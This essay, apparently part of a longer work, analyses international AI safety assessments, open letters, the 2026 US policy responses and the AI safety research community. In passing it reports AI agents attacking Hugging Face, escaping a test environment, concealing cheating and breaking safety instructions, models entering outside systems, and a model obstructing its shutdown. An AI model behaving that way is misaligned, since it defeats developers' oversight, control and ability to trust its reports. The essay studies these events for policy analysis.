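The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the nearest AI equivalent. Its second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content, and governments did not approve it line by line.

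The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. It concluded that current systems could not yet cause this, but were getting better at relevant abilities such as working without supervision.

The International AI Safety Report deals with disagreement mainly by describing it. The 2025 edition says that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it less likely but serious enough to deserve attention. That is accurate, but it doesn't tell a minister how many experts hold each view. The same edition is more useful on how loss of control could happen. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the report listed the capabilities associated with it, including scheming, persuasion, hacking and a system's ability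 to copy itself. Researchers can test for each of these without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

An international assessment of AI could not simply borrow the IPCC's scale of probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by listing the ways a reactor can fail, giving each a probability and combining them. This works when engineers can specify the failures in advance, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system. The paper found no consensus on the best method for AI, and most work on catastrophic risk is still qualitative. The IPCC's confidence scale would be easier to adopt, because a panel can say that evidence is limited and agreement is low without inventing a probability.

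### The UN panel

The UN now has a standing body for the same purpose. The General Assembly adopted that body's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members from 37 countries, whom the General Assembly appointed for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Each year the panel must summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, including where scientists disagree, without recommending policies. Its mandate excludes military uses.

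The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report represents a "broad consensus", and members do not have to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings that had broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Governments could not change the text, so the need for consensus seems to encourage caution even without government edits.

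The finding that received the most attention was stronger than anything in the UN panel's preliminary report. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* attributes to the panel a warning that there are no guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) shows that this came from Bengio's statement in the press release, where he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" it. In the report, the members agreed on the narrower claim that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that some already do. They added that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

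Even Bengio's version includes no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Hinton and LeCun could both accept it, although their estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand. Its usefulness depends on the form of precaution a government has adopted. If developers must prove that their systems are safe, the lack of a guarantee is a strong reason to stop them. If the government instead compares the cost of a measure with the risk the measure removes, it learns very little from Bengio's version.

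The panel reports disagreement about economics well. It cites forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold. Its passage on loss of control gives no comparable range, although it could have drawn one from surveys of experts. This may be because the members had only three months. But the panel has a mandate to document disagreement, and it should include the disagreement over loss of control, which matters most for precaution.

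### What scientists know and what they extrapolate

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat its uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

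Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's argument for taking the second lesson seriously. Developers can often reduce random mistakes by making a system more competent, but if the system is pursuing a goal its users don't want, greater competence can make it better at doing so.

At an event in New York the same day, several members, speaking for themselves rather than the panel, warned against apocalyptic language. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that a journalist had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who said AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected to treating AI risk as either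 the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, on which experts still disagree.

In the Hugging Face case, scientists know that agents escaped their test environment and tried to conceal their cheating. The claim that more capable agents would do the same, and that nobody could stop them, is an extrapolation. Bengio's distinction is useful because people who disagree about the extrapolation can still accept what is known. But governments can't base precaution only on what scientists know, because precaution means acting before the harm is established. The scientists who assessed ozone in 1986 also had to extrapolate, and they published a range of forecasts. A similar range for AI would be much less reliable, but it would show governments how much the experts disagree.

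dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that, on the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. The declaration also pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body. Diplomats had probably drafted most of it before the brief appeared, so it is weak evidence that the assessment changed anyone's position.

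### Agreement on research

Singapore instead asked experts what they should study. A meeting it hosted in May 2026 produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They agreed, for example, that researchers need tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. They also wanted clear limits on capabilities that would let a model undermine human control.

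The document records agreement on research priorities, not on the size of the risk, which helps explain how competitors could support it. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still want better tests, because doubts about reliability deter customers. The priorities also include child safety, mental health and cyberattacks, so contributors did not have to agree that loss of control matters more than any of these. They did agree on a remedy, but one that required little sacrifice from them. They also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so more research would not have been enough.

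Bommasani makes a more ambitious proposal, that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should help form a scientific consensus about the evidence. Writing before the UN panel existed, he argues that AI policy had no proper mechanism for this, which he distinguishes from producing evidence and summarising it. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and he proposes starting there with small trials that borrow from the IPCC. He thinks the international AI summits are too political for the job. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke at the first about threats to humanity, while her successor, JD Vance, told the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

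NeurIPS would be a good place to find out what machine learning researchers agree on. It would be less useful for questions of biology or government, because most specialists in those fields don't attend. The conference also depends heavily on AI companies for funding. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this, and they might, but a government that disliked the result could easily use the funding as a reason to dismiss it. That government would also have had no part in choosing the authors, unlike governments in the IPCC.

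So far, the AI assessments have mostly revealed agreement that already existed and, where members disagreed, found wording they could accept. It is hard to tell whether the assessments have created any agreement. The forecasters who debated AI risk for weeks in 2023 barely changed their estimates, which suggests that discussion alone may not create much. The UN panel could test whether its work creates agreement by asking members for anonymous estimates before they start a report and again when they finish.

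### Whether a yearly report can keep up

The IPCC published six full assessments in its first 37 years. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans one a year, and the next will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks three to eight times as long by the time of each new report. Some of the preliminary report was out of date when it appeared. It cited tests in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse than them on eight-hour tasks, and warned that systems had improved since.

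The International AI Safety Report concluded that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't disprove the report's conclusion, because people stopped the agents, and under the report's definition control is lost only if nobody has a clear way to regain it. The UN panel's brief uses a looser definition, which requires only that people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" a system. Because the definitions differ, a minister who read both could easily think that the evidence had changed more than it had.

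Short briefs are a sensible way to address the problem of speed. The panel published its brief on Hugging Face about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, though only as an advance unedited version. Yearly reports are probably frequent enough for conclusions that change slowly, such as whether anyone has a reliable method of controlling AI agents, but not for statements about what current systems cannot do, which governments should expect to go out of date within months.

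Faster reports would still not oblige governments to do anything. The Montreal Protocol required its members to review their controls in light of each new ozone assessment. The UN panel reports to a dialogue between governments, which have no agreed controls on AI to review.

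## Open letters on AI risk and what governments did after them

Experts who don't want to wait for a yearly assessment can publish an open letter, which needs no government mandate and can be a single sentence long. AI researchers and their allies published four prominent letters between March 2023 and July 2026. Governments acted on AI within months of a letter in 2023 and again in 2026, though the letters may not have been the reason.

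### What signatures can show

A thousand people willing to endorse an open letter could be nearly everyone in the field or a small minority, so the number of signatures doesn't show whether most of the field agrees.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, is a rare case in which someone roughly estimated how many people could have signed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces figures from Andrew Trask, who searched the list of signatories for company names on the day it came out and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

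| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The other 96 percent did not necessarily disagree. The letter had been public for less than a day, and many employees presumably work in sales, law or other jobs unrelated to research. If a fifth of the staff were researchers and nobody else signed, 21 percent of researchers would have signed. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the gap between Anthropic and Google may reflect who was approached as well as what employees thought. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an unofficial copy of the list, shows 267 of the first 1,134 signatories as anonymous, so outsiders can't judge their expertise.

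Signatories need not be AI experts. The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* labels some signatories "AI Scientists" and others "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes the musician Grimes, a former prime minister of Nepal and Emanuel Adler, who wrote the study of nuclear arms control experts. The organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A letter can do that without measuring consensus, because a researcher who worries in private may speak up after learning that respected colleagues worry too.

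### How the requests changed

| Letter | Organiser or drafter | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and others | All laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The world should make the risk of extinction a priority |
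| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and others | Governments should prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | OpenAI helped shape the wording | Over 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive | The US government should support an international effort to make a slowdown possible |

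The pause letter made the most immediate request, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) says that Silicon Valley did not heed it. Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. Yann LeCun refused to sign because he disagreed with the premise. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom TechTarget wrongly lists as a signatory, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause.

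Two months later Altman signed the extinction statement, which doesn't call for a pause. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, how likely that is or what anyone should do about it, so someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign it. Even so, *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing it, noted that no Meta executives had signed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet.

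The 2025 statement was much more demanding. It called for a ban on building superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and controllably, and strong public support (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Like the strong precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on developers, so a large enough group of dissenters could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Not all the signatories seem to have read it that way. Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

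The Future of Life Institute says more than 134,000 people have signed it, but none of the notable signatories Hardin names heads a leading AI company.

Many people in the industry supported "Pacing the Frontier" because it called for preparation instead of restraint. Its signatories wanted the "technical and governance tools" to slow AI development if necessary. They explained that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, which is the problem Barrett thinks treaties must solve. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

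Some signatories did want to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI ever faster, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race towards it. His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Both could sign because meeting the request would take little effort and keep open the option of slowing down later, much as storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 would have kept open the option of using it.

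Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this breadth had sacrificed too much clarity. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent hacking incidents, while some signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because fewer people would have signed a blunter text. He has a point about the signatures, but the wording didn't prevent misunderstanding. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that researchers had "begged" the government to slow AI down, a request the letter had carefully avoided making.

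SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was not on the July list. Information Age reports that it joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others that same week in an alliance to promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not join the alliance, and Willison notes that it was also absent from a letter defending such models. The two camps may disagree more about remedies than about danger, since it is hard to control the pace of a technology once anyone can download it.

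A co-authored paper usually has fewer names on it than an open letter, but its authors have to agree on more. If 20 researchers published a detailed argument that an intelligence explosion was likely, outsiders would learn that those 20 agreed on much more than a one-sentence statement, but they would still learn little about what the rest of the field thinks.

### The responses of 2023

In June 2023, about a week after the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September, when she called for a body like the IPCC for AI. Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, six days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park.

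These speeches show that politicians cited the statement, but they don't show that it changed their minds. Sunak's government had already announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a week before they signed. Those meetings seem to fit Haas's account of expert influence better than the public statement does. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they accepted no binding limits.

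President Biden went further on 30 October with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. This order has a weaker link to the letters. Biden's officials had met AI executives before the extinction statement, and Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden more to worry about.

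Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Researchers surveyed the month before were, if anything, more worried than those surveyed in 2023, so expert opinion had not moved toward his position. The government's AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up around the time of the order, survived but has been renamed twice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how the institute's mission has changed. An institution can survive without keeping the purpose experts wanted it to serve, which complicates Haas's view that institutions preserve experts' influence.

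### The shocks of 2026

Haas expects officials to seek experts' help after a crisis or shock, and several occurred in 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says this jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper.

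Trump's first formal response, an executive order of 2 June, was mild. *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) criticised it as "purely voluntary". But Nolan reports that over the next two months Anthropic had to suspend two newer models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model.

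These restrictions came before the July letter and were more forceful than any of the later responses described here. They are the best evidence that an event can prompt officials who are not already sympathetic to act, since this administration had scrapped Biden's much lighter reporting rules. But the danger was hacking rather than extinction, and officials did not have to choose between rival experts because Anthropic itself had described what its models could do.

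In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that its own models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Unlike in the April disclosure, the AI systems in these incidents had acted against their developers' intentions. Trump's technology adviser received a briefing on the OpenAI incident, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

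State legislators reacted more as Haas would predict, deferring to experts after a shock, although these experts worked for the companies that had caused it. On 3 September, the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called the incidents a "warning shot" and asked the companies to negotiate a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that the companies had the technical expertise.

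These events had less influence on the state laws themselves. California enacted its law in September 2025, before the superintelligence statement and the 2026 incidents. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, drew on the expert report that Governor Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. In California, at least, there is better evidence that this report shaped the law than that any of the letters did.

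### What lawmakers cited

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face attack and by Anthropic's models. But the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), though its headline is wrong about when the bill was introduced. The attack can't have given Lieu the idea, though it probably helped him make his case. He had already signed the extinction statement in 2023.

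Rep. Josh Gottheimer is the clearest example of a legislator who cited a letter. His office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) endorsed the letter a week after it appeared. He mentioned the July incidents before the letter, and said the incidents made it clear that the country needed mandatory rules, which the letter had not requested. He had already complained in June that Trump's order was voluntary, so neither the letter nor the incidents can explain why he wanted binding rules.

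The July letter may have had more influence on vocabulary. Anthropic had written in June about the need to "pace" AI development, and the letter turned the word into the name of a policy. By September, the state legislators were calling for initiatives to "pace the frontier" without mentioning the letter. As Litfin found with chlorine levels in the ozone debate, a phrase can shape the options that officials discuss even when they don't credit its source.

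On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Two days later, unnamed sources told Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill largely because of his resignation, as LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Few letters could win the attention of Thune, who led the Senate's Republican majority. Coxon had given up his job, whereas the July letter's signatories had endorsed a text their employers supported. He also said plainly that AI could kill everyone, which the letter had left vague, and several researchers publicly confirmed it. One was Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and said that preventing such an outcome had been his "day job".

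Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposal to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence the week before Coxon resigned. He therefore can't have inspired it, though Sanders did cite insiders' warnings afterwards. The journalist Maura Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would make the ban permanent and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill goes further than the 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift the ban if scientists and the public came to support developing superintelligence.

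None of this quickly produced a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

### The accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that the accord left room for future regulation but relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. The accord came less than three months after the incidents, the July letter and Coxon's resignation, so we can't tell from its timing which of them influenced it.

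Diplomacy came closer to what the July signatories had requested. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping. Afterwards, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents. The channel could help both governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't give them a way to slow development or check that the other has done so. Several leaders at the United Nations had also called for restraint. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) welcomed their words but said the situation required practical solutions.

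On this evidence, demonstrations of what AI systems could do influenced policy more than the letters did. The April disclosure led an unsympathetic administration to restrict specific models, and the July incidents gave legislators their main public argument. The resignation apparently got the attention of Senate leaders, but only unnamed sources say so. Press releases also don't reliably show motives, since politicians cite whatever they expect to persuade people, and a letter could have influenced an adviser who never mentioned it.

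### After the midterm elections

The November elections may matter more than any of these events. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters who object to a data centre because of their electricity bills may have no opinion about extinction risk.

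Industry leaders have since asked for much more than they did in July. On 30 November, Amodei called for the government to have the power to halt development of a dangerous model. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that he also wants Congress to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may surpass people.

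According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days and covers research to improve future models. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 fits the July signatories' argument that competition limits what a company will do alone.

By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection, compulsory incident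 reports and kill switches might attract that much support, but expects stronger rules to fall short unless concern about AI grows.

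## Whether AI safety researchers have the authority of an epistemic community

The legislators whose votes could override a veto can't check most claims about advanced AI themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. Many of the warnings come from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, organisations and funders who work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Opponents treat this community as a lobby. Haas's four criteria for an epistemic community help to test that charge, because a group can meet them whether or not its warnings are right.

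Haas also requires recognised expertise. Hinton and Bengio have plenty, but the field as a whole gained academic respect only recently. David Krueger, also an AI professor, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics used to dismiss it as "very fringe".

### Shared values

Members share a reason to act, since they think the chance of a catastrophe justifies devoting a career to the problem. Many came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Frazier argues in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024) that nobody can define the community precisely, because people belong to it by sharing certain worries. This makes the criterion of a shared reason to act too easy to meet, since anyone who counts as a member already has those worries.

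People disagree more about which harms count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that the field includes any research meant to reduce harm from AI. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often think and talk in ways that conflict with this view. On the simple view, someone who studies biased hiring software works on AI safety, but people would more often call them an AI ethics researcher.

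AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. That figure probably overstates the separation, because the paper's percentages fit together exactly if the calculation excludes authors who publish on both subjects. These are about half of the authors with at least two papers. But the links between the fields are fragile, since 5 percent of the papers account for more than 85 percent of those links.

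### Shared causal beliefs

Safety researchers agree more about the mechanism of a catastrophe than AI researchers in general do, but less than outsiders might expect. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may not have doubted it, since not every interview covered it. Some interviewees worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or a gradual loss of human power. McLean couldn't interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where belief in a takeover is strong.

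Campos and Schiff describe an older split in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought it would be extremely hard to give a powerful AI system human values, and expected AI to improve very suddenly at some point. A second group, which gained influence after 2015 and included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, thought the technical problems were more manageable and progress would be gradual. The difference matters a great deal for policy because developers can learn from small failures if progress is gradual, but a sudden leap might give them none.

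MIRI's history also bears on Haas's prediction that members of an epistemic community would change course if findings undermined their beliefs. Its founders started it in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. In 2005, after concluding that advanced AI could do enormous harm, they turned to countering the risks. They gave up their original aim when their causal beliefs changed, as Haas would predict. A harder test would be whether people whose jobs now depend on the danger would leave those jobs if it turned out to be small.

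### Shared tests of validity

The community's weakest point is its standards of evidence. Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* why safety researchers can't simply borrow those of mainstream AI. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, and a public benchmark is a reasonable way to show it. Safety researchers often need to show that a system will never do something. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000. The result is even weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested.

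Navaie checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Nine discussed the remaining risk or uncertainty, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. This is weaker evidence than Navaie suggests, because one person coded the papers and there was no comparison group from mainstream AI. A paper can also rarely cite a replication of its own main result, since other researchers usually attempt one only after the paper is published.

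Transformer reports that many safety researchers skip peer review because even the fastest conferences take about three months. They publish on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Other AI researchers also rely on preprints, and peer review in the field works poorly, with some overworked reviewers having ChatGPT do their reviews. Safety researchers differ more from other AI researchers in whose criticism they seek. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided mainstream venues, one reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

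Some outsiders doubt the field's standards. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with the ape language studies of 50 years ago. The paper warns that researchers who already believe in the danger may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises the community for having no single unifying text, which leaves critics without a standard argument to answer.

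That complaint is fair about the overall case for catastrophe, but researchers can test many of the claims within it. For example, Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran their own tests to find out why a model had obstructed its shutdown in Palisade's experiment. Both teams accepted an experiment as the way to settle the question, and so would most AI researchers. They have no comparable experiment for the systems the community fears most, because those systems don't exist yet.

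### A common policy aim

The members all want to prevent a catastrophe, but they disagree about how. Some of McLean's interviewees said the movement had made a mistake by helping the leading AI companies and so fuelling a race, while others said it had been wrong to call for a pause. Some members want to use AI systems to automate safety research, which requires better AI systems, while others want to stop building them until someone has solved the problem.

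Such disagreements are hard to settle, as a dispute over one grant shows. Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, once gave $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say this sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over OpenAI's safety work. Two people with the same fears about AI could take opposite sides, because the grant's effect depends on what would have happened without it.

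The arms control experts Adler studied also had factions, but they could offer governments a specific measure, a limit on missile defences. The AI safety community agrees on research, testing and some kind of regulation, which is less than a treaty needs. It loosely meets Haas's definition of an epistemic community, and smaller groups within it, such as the people who want an immediate halt, meet that definition better.

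### Why its influence has been limited

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish (2025) argues that AI safety researchers acquired many attributes of an epistemic community but no lasting influence in either country. Kalish blames competition between the two powers. In the United States, the Biden administration was receptive at first, but political divisions, pressure to deregulate and a focus on strategic advantage followed. In China, some experts held official positions, but the government put ideological conformity and national security first.

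China's experts did have some influence. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a significant shift in how people in China's AI field discussed safety. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces CnAISDA, China's AI safety body, to the worries of a few scientists in the late 2010s. Chinese experts gained standing at home by attending the Bletchley summit and signing the 2023 extinction statement, and a small group with foreign contacts then developed CnAISDA. This is close to the route Haas describes, although safety still ranked below economic growth.

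Rivalry is a plausible obstacle, but Kalish's comparison can't show that it was the main one, because both countries were competing throughout. The superpowers were at least as hostile when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Britain, which is not competing on the same scale, hosted the Bletchley summit but accepted no binding limits there either. The lack of an agreed remedy may be as much of an obstacle as rivalry.

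Competition can also help some of the community's proposals. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that American controls on chip exports are mostly about competing with China, but also count as safety measures because they limit who can build the most powerful systems. The Trump administration's 2026 restrictions on AI models, which came after Kalish finished the thesis, fit this pattern because they responded to a hacking threat. A government can adopt a policy that safety researchers favour without accepting their account of the danger.

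### How the field grew

Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors studied how the community recruits people and spreads its ideas. A summary by Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre, lists the four activities they examined:

- Online forums and career advice bring in newcomers and direct them to jobs.
- Forecasts put dates and probabilities on advanced AI and its dangers.
- Research papers turn a moral concern into technical problems that people can work on.
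- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the community has chosen.

Ahmed and co-authors imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks. The student realises only later how much one community has shaped these decisions. By then the community's members work across industry, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and co-authors think this ensures the community a continuing say in debates about AI.

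The study shows why a thousand community members who agree may not have reached their views independently. It doesn't show that the community is wrong, since every academic field recruits students and tells them which problems matter. Ahmed and co-authors also use a looser definition than Haas's. Theirs requires shared values and methods of producing knowledge but not a common policy aim.

### Who pays

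Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given the field $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than its total through 2023.

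A few organisations receive much of this money. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research group led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's staff have also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. That makes sense if time is short, but it gives a handful of people a lot of power over what the field studies.

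AI companies employ many of the other researchers. Transformer reports that the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Employees who own shares have more at stake. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $400,000 if a new rule cut the company's value by a fifth.

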